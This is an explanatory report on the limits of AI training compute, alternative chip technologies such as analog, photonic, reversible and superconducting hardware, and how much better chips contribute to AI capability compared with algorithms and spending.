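Latency, the delay before a calculation or message completes, also imposes an absolute limit. Training updates the parameters after each batch of examples, and the layers must run in order. The paper assumes 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and 9 microseconds for each. One update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allows about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can see at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have 430 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives

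6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ operations

More GPUs cannot raise this limit, because the delays remain however finely developers divide the work.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Doubling the batch size quadruples it, and so does halving the number of layers. But a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of how to change the parameters, and past a certain size the extra precision helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root, as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found, efficient training could reach 3 × 10³³ operations. Many developers train smaller models on more data because smaller models are cheaper to run. This lowers the latency limit, to 2 × 10³⁰ operations at 200 tokens per parameter.

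With racks of 72 GPUs, latency probably becomes a constraint before bandwidth does. With Rubin's specifications, the paper's formula gives a bandwidth limit of roughly 10³¹ operations, well above the 3 × 10³⁰ at which latency starts to reduce efficiency. The formula is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, but the paper also found that latency came first for H100s with fast links between servers. It estimates that better interconnects could reduce latency about tenfold at most, which would raise the latency limits a hundredfold.

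The model does not cover reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The AI model generates those attempts token by token, so memory bandwidth slows this kind of training at any scale. For the largest conventional runs, money may be the first limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

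## Could chips built on different physics do much better?

No chip built on different physics has yet been shown to run a large model accurately with less energy per operation than the best digital accelerators. Analog memory arrays come closest when a chip serves one user at a time, because they don't have to fetch the model's parameters. One of the largest gains reported on a working language model comes from an ordinary digital chip with a single model's parameters permanently wired in.

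A fair comparison of chips measures the energy the whole system uses per operation, at the accuracy a large model needs. At peak speed, Nvidia's Rubin uses 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, 103 to 131 at 8 bits, and 450 to 575 at 16 bits, counting everything in the package, including memory. Developers of new hardware often quote only the energy of the multiplication and leave out the energy used by the circuits that feed numbers in, read results out and store the model.

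### Multiplying with memory cells

In analog in-memory computing, a memory cell stores a parameter, or weight, as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the cell. By Ohm's law, the current is the conductance times the voltage across the cell, so applying a voltage multiplies that voltage by the weight without moving the weight out of memory. The cells in a column all feed one wire, where their currents add up by Kirchhoff's current law.

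The following array has two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 30 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 10 | 40 |
| Current (microamperes) | 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 | 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 |

If 0.1 volts and 10 microsiemens each stand for 1, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the weights are 3 and 1 in column A and 2 and 4 in column B. The correct answers are 7 for column A and 8 for column B. The four cells together give off 2.5 microwatts. If the currents flow for 10 nanoseconds, the calculation uses 25 femtojoules, or about 3 femtojoules per operation, counting one multiplication and one addition for each cell. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two cells.

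The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to measure each column's current. *Green Light* (2026), a study of optical accelerators, lists a converter that draws 2.55 milliwatts at a billion readings a second, or 2,550 femtojoules per reading. Reading both columns would take about 200 times as much energy as the small array. With 512 rows, each reading would cover 1,024 operations, so the converter would use only 2.5 femtojoules per operation.

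But longer columns produce sums that need more bits. The exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights takes 21 bits, and the energy a converter uses roughly doubles with each additional bit. A 21-bit converter would use about 8,000 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, so designers use 8 bits or fewer and accept the rounding error.

The cells also add errors. Programming never gives exactly the intended conductance, every reading is noisy, and conductances drift over time. If the 30-microsiemens cell drifts to 27, column A delivers 6.4 microamperes, and a converter with steps of 1 microampere outputs 6 instead of 7.

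### A flash-memory chip, and a language model in simulation

IBM and the memory manufacturer Micron have greatly raised the number of weights that fit on an analog chip. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-nanometre logic die bonded to a wafer of 3D flash memory, which stacks its cells in tiers. The chip holds about 25 million weights, each programmed to one of 16 levels, and the measured errors give them an effective precision of between 3 and 4 bits. At an effective precision of 3 bits, an array performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule, or 240 femtojoules per operation.

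The team programmed an image classifier with 11 million weights onto the chip and ran everything outside the arrays in software. On CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten categories, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 96.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it fell from 79.8 to 76.6 percent.

The arrays use about twice as much energy per operation as Rubin at 8 bits, and about four times as much at 4 bits. The prototype's older manufacturing process and extra test circuits account for part of the gap. An earlier IBM chip, which used phase-change memory, reached 20 trillion operations per joule, but its errors were nearly twice as large.

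Analog arrays would save energy in a machine serving a single user, but not in a busy data centre. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section, Rubin uses 5.4 joules per token to read the parameters for one user. When 456 users share the reading, it uses only about 0.03 joules per token in total, including arithmetic. At 240 femtojoules per operation, analog arrays would use about 0.05 joules per token regardless of the number of users, which is about 100 times less than Rubin uses with one user but more than it uses with 456.

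The saving is smaller in long conversations. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones, multiplies numbers the model has just produced, so digital circuits still have to do this step. Reading the key-value cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes about 0.9 joules per token on either kind of chip. At that length, the saving for one user falls from a factor of about 100 to about 7.

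Density also determines how much chip area a model needs. At the flash chip's 5 million weights per square millimetre, the same model would fill about 23 of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print, compared with more than 1,700 at the phase-change chip's density.

A separate problem is that large models can lose accuracy on such arrays. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated arrays of resistive memory with 6-bit converters as they would behave one day after programming. In the simulation, Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, scored 27.0 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.4 percent in ordinary digital arithmetic. The usual remedy is to retrain the model with simulated noise, which can take billions of tokens.

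Their alternative changes the values the array produces without changing the final result. All columns share one converter range, so a single large output makes the converter measure all the others coarsely. Karfakis and Gupta multiply the weights in advance by a rotation matrix that spreads large values out. Outputs of 100, 0, 0 and 0, for example, become four values of size 50, which need only half the range. Digital circuits then undo the rotation. Together with two similar changes, to the inputs and to their average values, this raised Phi-4's score to 72.2 percent. A real chip may have faults that the simulation lacks, but the result suggests that limited precision need not prevent such chips from running large models.

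### Multiplying with light

Optical hardware can multiply numbers without switching a transistor. If a beam's brightness represents 0.5 and a modulator lets 30 percent of the light through, the beam that emerges represents 0.15. A photodetector that collects several beams adds their values. An optical core with n inputs and n outputs performs n² multiplications but needs only n input converters and n output converters, so its energy use grows much more slowly than the number of multiplications. Beams of different wavelengths can also share a core.

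Sending a signal a long way or to many places causes less delay in a waveguide than in an electrical wire, because a waveguide has no capacitance to charge. The speed of light itself contributes little. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that signals in a good electrical line travel about as fast as light in a silicon waveguide.

Conversion uses up much of the energy saved. Based on the components in *Green Light*, a 4-bit input converter and an output converter running at 10 billion values a second together use about 8 picojoules per pair of values. In a core with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, that is 31 femtojoules per operation, about half of Rubin's total at 4 bits. Converting 8-bit inputs would take 16 times as much energy as converting 4-bit inputs, by the formula Zhu and colleagues use. Conversion would then use about 320 femtojoules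 per operation, well above Rubin's total at 8 bits. A core with 512 inputs and 512 outputs would reduce this to about 80 femtojoules, not counting lasers, memory and amplifiers.

The lasers also have to make up for lost light. Every 3 decibels of loss doubles the required power, and so does every extra bit of output precision.

Optical components are large because they cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. Lightmatter, a US company, built 14 by 25 millimetre cores, each with 128 by 128 multipliers, so each multiplier takes up about 0.02 square millimetres. At the density of TSMC's N2 process, that area could hold more than 6 million transistors, or over a thousand digital 16-bit multipliers. An optical core has to run much faster or use many wavelengths to make up for this lower density.

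Neural networks also need a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Light beams of ordinary brightness pass through each other unchanged, so most designs convert the signal back to electronics after every layer to perform this step, and each conversion uses energy.

Lightmatter's photonic processor is still the strongest measured result at useful accuracy. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it ran the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT about as accurately as digital chips do. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 1,200 femtojoules per operation, more than the H100's figure of about 700 and Rubin's of 450 to 575.

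Designs that also do the addition in light are further behind. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs. At its projected power of 2.5 watts, most of it for converters and amplifiers, it uses about 46,000 femtojoules per operation. Its results were off by 11 percent on average even after the team averaged four readings, and it classified 72 percent of a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Larger cores would help. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports that the efficiency of another optical system rose about 32-fold as the matrices grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers on a side, but even at the largest size it only matched an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card from 2021.

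*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites modelling work that also finds an energy benefit mainly for large models and large batches. The British company Lumai is targeting a suitable task, processing long prompts. Its announcement *A first for optical compute* (2026) describes a server that runs versions of the Llama language model with 8 and 70 billion parameters and, according to the company, uses up to 90 percent less energy than conventional hardware. If measurements confirm this, it would be the best result in the field, but the announcement gives no speed, power or accuracy figures.

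The German company Q.ANT (2026) has run an image-generating model on its second-generation optical processor. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing*, Q.ANT's design keeps weights, inputs and outputs in ordinary external memory, so it does not make moving data more efficient. Lightmatter has put off optical computing. Its *A New Kind of Computer* describes the technology as research for the future and says the problem to solve today is connecting chips to one another.

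### Recovering the energy of a switch

An ordinary CMOS gate turns energy into heat because it connects a wire suddenly to the full supply voltage. Adiabatic logic raises the supply gradually instead, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. To charge a capacitance C to voltage V through a resistance R in time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat is

I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV²

Charging a capacitance suddenly loses ½CV². Ramping the supply voltage up over 10 times RC loses a fifth of that, and ramping it over 100 times RC loses a fiftieth, so halving the loss takes twice as long. When the supply ramps down again, the charge flows back into it and most of the energy returns.

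The charge can return only through a transistor that a signal keeps switched on while the wire carries a 1. If the circuit has already overwritten its inputs, no such signal exists, and the stored energy becomes heat. A fully reversible circuit therefore keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and runs the calculation backwards to clear the rest. These steps erase no information, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to them. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, counts the extra wires, unwanted outputs and backward steps as overhead to weigh against the recovered energy.

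In practice, leakage limits how much energy slower ramps can save. Slower ramps reduce the switching loss but give transistors more time to leak, and the total is lowest when the two losses are equal. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) reports simulations showing further losses that slower ramps do not remove, including one from charging the output twice.

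In August 2025, the London company Vaire tested Ice River, the most complete reversible chip so far. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. It was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonator, the circuit that supplies the ramps and takes the energy back. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* reports that Ice River's logic consisted of simple shift registers and adders. At the rate AI chips have recently become more efficient, a 30 percent saving equals about one year of progress.

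Earlier work claimed larger gains. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites a measured saving of about fivefold in a 130-nanometre process. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) projects gains of up to nearly 400-fold, but with each die running slowly, at about a hundredth of a watt. Even if Rubin's work took 400 times less power, it would need about 450 such dies. Stacking many cool dies might make this practical, but only if silicon became much cheaper.

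The power supply may be the hardest part. A reversible chip exchanges about as much power with its resonator as an ordinary chip would turn into heat, and the resonator loses a fraction of this in every cycle, mostly in its inductors. According to DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, but none has scaled them up to a commercial product. He mainly blames inductor losses. Superconducting inductors lose far less, but converting Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, would take hundreds of layers of them. DeBenedictis thinks the small, cold chips that control quantum computers would be a better first use.

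### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits switch with Josephson junctions, pairs of superconductors separated by a barrier about a nanometre thick. When the current through a junction exceeds a critical value, the junction produces a voltage pulse a few picoseconds long. The pulse's energy is roughly the critical current times the magnetic flux quantum, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. At a typical critical current of 100 microamperes, the energy is 0.2 attojoules, less than a hundredth of the 30 to 50 attojoules that Mamaluy and colleagues calculated for a present-day transistor.

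Cooling cancels this advantage. The usual niobium circuits work at about 4 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator needs (300 − 4)/4 = 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, and large real ones need roughly 250 to 500. With cooling included, each pulse uses 50 to 100 attojoules, about as much as a switching event in Rubin, including its wire.

Adiabatic superconducting circuits, which change state gradually, use much less energy. Around 2020, a group at Yokohama National University demonstrated a simple processor with more than 20,000 junctions, each using about 0.0014 attojoules per switch. Including the energy for cooling, each switch uses around a hundredth of the energy of a switching event in Rubin, though each gate needs several junctions.

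Memory is a bigger obstacle for AI. A superconducting memory stores each bit as a current circulating in a loop micrometres across. Experimental memories hold a few million bits per square centimetre, while TSMC expects 4.8 billion for the SRAM of its A14 process. At 4 million bits per square centimetre, storing a model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters would take 20 square metres of this memory. The parameters would therefore have to stay in conventional memory, which would use as much energy as before.

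Cooling ordinary CMOS to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is a milder option. DeBenedictis mentions a US defence research programme that aims for 25 times the performance per watt this way. Removing each watt of heat at that temperature takes roughly 10 more watts of power, so the net gain would be only about twofold.

### Drawing samples from thermal noise

Digital chips use energy to keep their circuits predictable. In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) name four rules that take energy to enforce: a gate's output depends only on its present inputs, signals travel one way, the same inputs always give the same result, and a shared clock keeps everything in step. They argue that chips that relax some of these rules could do more with fewer components. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital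 circuit might need only a handful of parts on such a chip.

Thermodynamic computing uses thermal noise to compute, so its outputs are unpredictable. The voltage on a 1-femtofarad capacitor at room temperature fluctuates by about √(kT/C), or 2 millivolts, so each measurement gives a random number from a bell curve. Coupling several capacitors correlates their fluctuations, and the matrix of covariances equals kT times the inverse of the capacitance matrix. Measuring the noise is therefore a way to invert a matrix, an operation that takes a digital chip many steps. But estimating a variance to within 1 percent takes about 20,000 independent measurements, so the method is better suited to problems that need random samples than to ones that need exact answers.

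The evidence so far comes from small problems. Aifer and colleagues cite an Ising machine, a circuit that settles into low-energy arrangements of coupled bits, which solved 1,440-variable problems over 1,000 times faster than conventional processors. On larger problems, such prototypes often lose their advantage because loading and reading data takes too long. Several of the paper's authors work at Normal Computing, which develops thermodynamic chips. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, presents the company's CN101 chip.

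Such chips could do little of the work in today's language models. By Amdahl's law, which Aifer and colleagues stress, speeding up a fraction x of a program makes the whole at most 1/(1 − x) times faster. A language model draws one random sample per token after some 200 billion ordinary operations, so a chip that drew samples instantly would save almost nothing. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are a better fit, but they also use a large neural network at each step. Aifer and colleagues therefore propose redesigning algorithms so that the physical circuit does more of the work. The case for saving energy this way depends on whether the new algorithms can match the old ones in quality.

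### Building the model into the chip

A chip that will only ever run one model doesn't need rewritable memory for its weights. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that read-only cells in computing arrays can be less than a tenth the size of programmable ones. They describe the HC1, a digital chip from the start-up Taalas with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B wired in. It reportedly generates about 10,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, while using about a tenth of the power. The advantage would probably be smaller against GPUs working on large batches. The HC1 still has to store and read a key-value cache.

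A related proposal encodes the weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires and predicts about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. No one has yet measured this on a working chip.

Wright and colleagues want to go much further and have a physical medium run the whole network. In their main example, laser pulses would travel through a glass tube a metre long and a millimetre wide, whose internal structure encodes a trillion parameters. They estimate that one pass through the model would use 100 microjoules, compared with 1 joule on a GPU. Their GPU figure assumes 1 picojoule per operation and one operation per parameter. At Rubin's 8-bit efficiency and two operations per parameter, a GPU would use 0.2 to 0.26 joules, still more than 2,000 times as much as the tube. But Wright and colleagues call their estimates for the surrounding electronics rough guesses, and nobody knows how to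 make such a tube or train a model for it.

One objection to fixed chips is that models change faster than hardware. Chen and colleagues say development cycles last months for AI and years for chips. Wright and colleagues reply that developers release major new models about once a year and that factories could make new fixed chips at the same pace. The HC1 shows how hard that is, since Taalas unveiled it in 2026 with a model built in, Llama 3.1, that Meta had released in 2024.

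How long a fixed chip stays useful depends on how fast programmable chips and models improve. Suppose it starts with a tenfold energy advantage, programmable chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, and the computation needed for a given model quality falls by two-thirds each year. The advantage would then disappear in about 19 months. If models did not change, it would last almost seven years. Fixed chips are therefore better suited to stable tasks, such as speech recognition in a device, than to running the most capable models. Leaving a small share of the weights programmable would allow some updates.

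### Why digital chips have kept winning

Digital chips have usually overtaken rival hardware while it was still in development. The same risk once kept specialised chips niche. The table shows how much of an initial efficiency lead would remain after five years of development if digital chips improve by 40 percent a year, the recent rate, or by 18 percent a year, the rate TSMC's roadmap implies for transistors alone.

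| Lead at the start | Left after five years at 40% | Left after five years at 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.9-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 100-fold | 19-fold | 44-fold |

A chip built on different physics and expected to offer less than a tenfold improvement is a poor bet if conventional chips keep improving at their recent pace, but a more reasonable one if their progress slows.

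Software is another obstacle. Aifer and colleagues describe a "hardware lottery", in which algorithms succeed partly because they suit the available chips. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, spread partly because GPUs are good at multiplying large matrices. Methods that would suit noisy or analog hardware have had far less attention, and new hardware has to run software written for GPUs. Some recent projects aim to work with existing software. The processor that Meyer and colleagues built accepts networks from PyTorch, the standard programming framework for AI, and Q.ANT says outside developers have compiled a PyTorch model for its chip.

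Designing and making unusual chips is also slow. Digital designers have software that lays out billions of transistors automatically, but the designers of Ice River did much of their work by hand, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. Optical chips need precise alignment with fibres. Meyer and colleagues lost about 4 decibels of light in connecting fibres to their chip, so their laser has to be 2.5 times as powerful. Optics & Photonics News' *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor* lists alignment costs among the reasons some companies have scaled back or moved to other products. Flash-based analog chips have an advantage here because memory factories already make the cells in huge numbers.

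Some conditions have improved for alternatives to conventional digital chips. A chip that does little besides matrix multiplication can now find a large market, and analog and fixed-weight chips avoid much of the energy-intensive movement of data. Neural networks also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in accounting software. But digital chips now benefit from the same tolerance by using 4-bit numbers, which has removed much of the advantage that imprecise hardware once had.

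Analog, reversible and superconducting hardware is unlikely to do much of the world's AI computing before the early 2030s. It is mostly at the test-chip stage, with less software and manufacturing experience behind it than digital chips have. Even for a new version of a familiar transistor, TSMC needs five to seven years to reach full output.

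## How much do better chips add to AI capability?

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in computing power used to train leading AI models, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Algorithms have also improved, so better chips directly account for a smaller share of the growth in capability, probably about an eighth. Their indirect contribution is harder to measure, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips.

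### From dollars to operations

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Compute is spending times operations per dollar, and

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

so the three figures nearly agree. On a logarithmic scale, chips supply ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5, or 25 percent of the growth, and spending supplies 78 percent. (The shares exceed 100 percent because 5.2 is slightly more than 5.) Epoch also lists longer training runs as a source of growth, but a longer run occupies the chips for more hours, so the cost figure should already include it.

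Two of the rates start in 2020 and the third in 2023, and nobody has shown that chips improved at the same pace between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for chip improvement, 36 to 66 percent a year, puts chips' share between 19 and 31 percent. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses lower estimates, with spending growing 2.6-fold a year and operations per dollar 1.35-fold. Together these give 3.5-fold growth in compute a year, but the share from chips is again about a quarter.

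Shorter number formats could raise the hardware share. Epoch's price-performance measure is based on bits, but training compute is a count of operations, whatever their bit length. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get twice the compute from the same chip without changing the chip's price-performance score. One such switch since 2020 would add about 7 percentage points to the hardware share.

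The 5-fold trend depends on outside estimates, since most developers keep their figures secret. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

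Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in the world's total computing capacity than of the growth in the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, better chips supplied about 44 percent of that growth.

### From operations to capability

Scaling laws describe how a model improves as its training compute grows. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in a large body of text, and its average error is called the loss. The loss falls roughly as a small power of compute over many orders of magnitude. Early studies found exponents of around 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A year's progress in chips, which increases compute by 49 percent, would lower it by 2 percent.

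Loss is not the same as usefulness, so researchers also relate compute to test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The study then fits

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

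The 0.168 estimate comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in one generation share algorithms and data, so differences between them come mainly from compute.

A 5-fold increase in compute adds 0.27 units of capability (0.168 × ln 5). Better algorithms add about 0.30 units a year. The total is 0.57 units a year, close to the observed 0.55. A 1.49-fold improvement in chips adds only 0.067 units, about 12 percent of the yearly gain.

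The same study converts its scale into the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. A full year of progress multiplies that length by 7.6, while a year of chip progress alone multiplies it by 1.28.

The coefficient is uncertain. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, which puts the contribution from chips between 9 and 15 percent. The formula also treats capability as one number, although models differ in their strengths, and it counts only the compute used in training.

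### How fast do algorithms improve?

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so halving the operations used to train a model while doubling algorithmic efficiency leaves effective compute unchanged. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplied 4.5-fold yearly growth in physical compute by a 3-fold gain from algorithms, for a total of more than 10-fold. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining, such as better tool use, added another factor of 3.

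Ho and colleagues' benchmark study gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year for algorithmic progress, with a range of 1 to 50. The estimate rose to 9-fold when the team looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, based on the least compute any model needed to reach a given score. One reader objected that this result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with much less.

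The table combines each estimate with 5-fold growth in physical compute. Spending supplies whatever algorithms and chips do not.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms | Share from chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate, for 2012–2023) | 15× | 41% | 15% |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, central) | 30× | 53% | 12% |
| 9× (Ho and colleagues, best algorithms) | 45× | 58% | 10% |
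| 16× (MIRI, low) | 80× | 63% | 9% |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 300× | 72% | 7% |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ twentyfold, but the share from chips only halves between the top row and the bottom.

"Algorithms" here also covers data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-millionth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra, and leading companies have recipes and data they don't publish.

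Prices provide separate evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, but that much of the progress on hard benchmarks had required more expensive models. A 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips accounts for 17 to 25 percent of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied by task. Prices also depend on profit margins and competition, so neither figure measures algorithmic progress alone.

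Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has better data than outside researchers, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability, but he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so not all of the gain is algorithmic.

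Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Better chips are unlikely to explain much of this, since performance per dollar at most doubled each year even during the switch to Blackwell. Larger runs, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed. Improvement on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much.

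### Why better algorithms need chips

Dividing AI progress into separate shares for algorithms and chips understates the value of chips, because finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which ideas will improve a large model, so they train many trial models and compare them.

A rough calculation suggests that only a small share of a developer's compute goes into finished models. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and reaches 40 percent of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related facilities in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 70 times the cost of that run. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, running models for customers, and new facilities.

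Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under the assumed exponents for compute and labour, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37 percent if labour stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that counting this extra compute lowers the share due to AI to under 50 percent. The exact numbers depend on the exponents, but the basic point that compute matters is sound, because ideas have little value if researchers lack the compute to test them.

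Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute helps produce better algorithms. In a model like theirs, slower growth in compute delays progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing research.

Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the efficiency gains from new algorithms grow as models use more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations matches what 2025 algorithms would have achieved with 10²⁶, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might have matched only what the old ones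 would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure progress every few months, because compute grows little in that time. It could be larger over five years.

### Five years with frozen chips

If chips stopped improving today but spending on training kept growing 3.5-fold a year, both spending and training compute would be 525 times as high after five years. If chips instead kept improving by 49 percent a year, each dollar would buy 7.3 times as many operations, and compute would be about 3,860 times as high.

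The next table converts this into capability with the formula from the benchmark study. The last column assumes that frozen chips also slow algorithmic research, in line with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45. By the fifth year, researchers would have 7.3 times less compute than on the present trend and would progress at 41 percent of the speed. Over the five years, they would make 3.3 years' worth of algorithmic progress.

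| After five years | Chips keep improving | Chips frozen, research unaffected | Chips frozen, research slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | × 525 | × 525 | × 525 |
| Operations per dollar | × 7.3 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Training compute | × 3,860 | × 525 | × 525 |
| Capability from compute (units) | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Capability from algorithms (units) | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| Total gain (units) | 2.87 | 2.54 | 2.03 |

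If chips stopped improving but research continued unaffected, AI would be about 7 months behind the trend after five years. If research slowed too, the delay would be about a year and a half, though that is probably an overestimate, because slower research would leave more of the easy ideas for later. Even so, most of the delay could come from slower research rather than smaller training runs. These estimates also depend on the rate of chip progress, whose confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year puts the five-year difference in compute between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold.

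Spending on compute cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. Anthropic's spending was close to $40 billion at an annual rate in late 2026, and three more years of 3.5-fold growth would bring it to $1.7 trillion. As spending growth slows, better chips supply a larger share of the growth in compute. They would supply half of that growth if spending grew by 49 percent a year, and all of it if spending stayed flat. However spending changes, developers would have 7.3 times as much compute after five years as they would if chips stopped improving.

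### Five years on a fixed power supply

Electricity can limit a developer who has plenty of money. With a fixed power supply, compute grows only if chips do more operations per joule. Epoch AI says AI hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a site could do 5.4 times as many operations after five years with the same power supply. If efficiency grew by only 18 percent a year, the most that TSMC's roadmap implies for transistors, the site could do 2.3 times as many.

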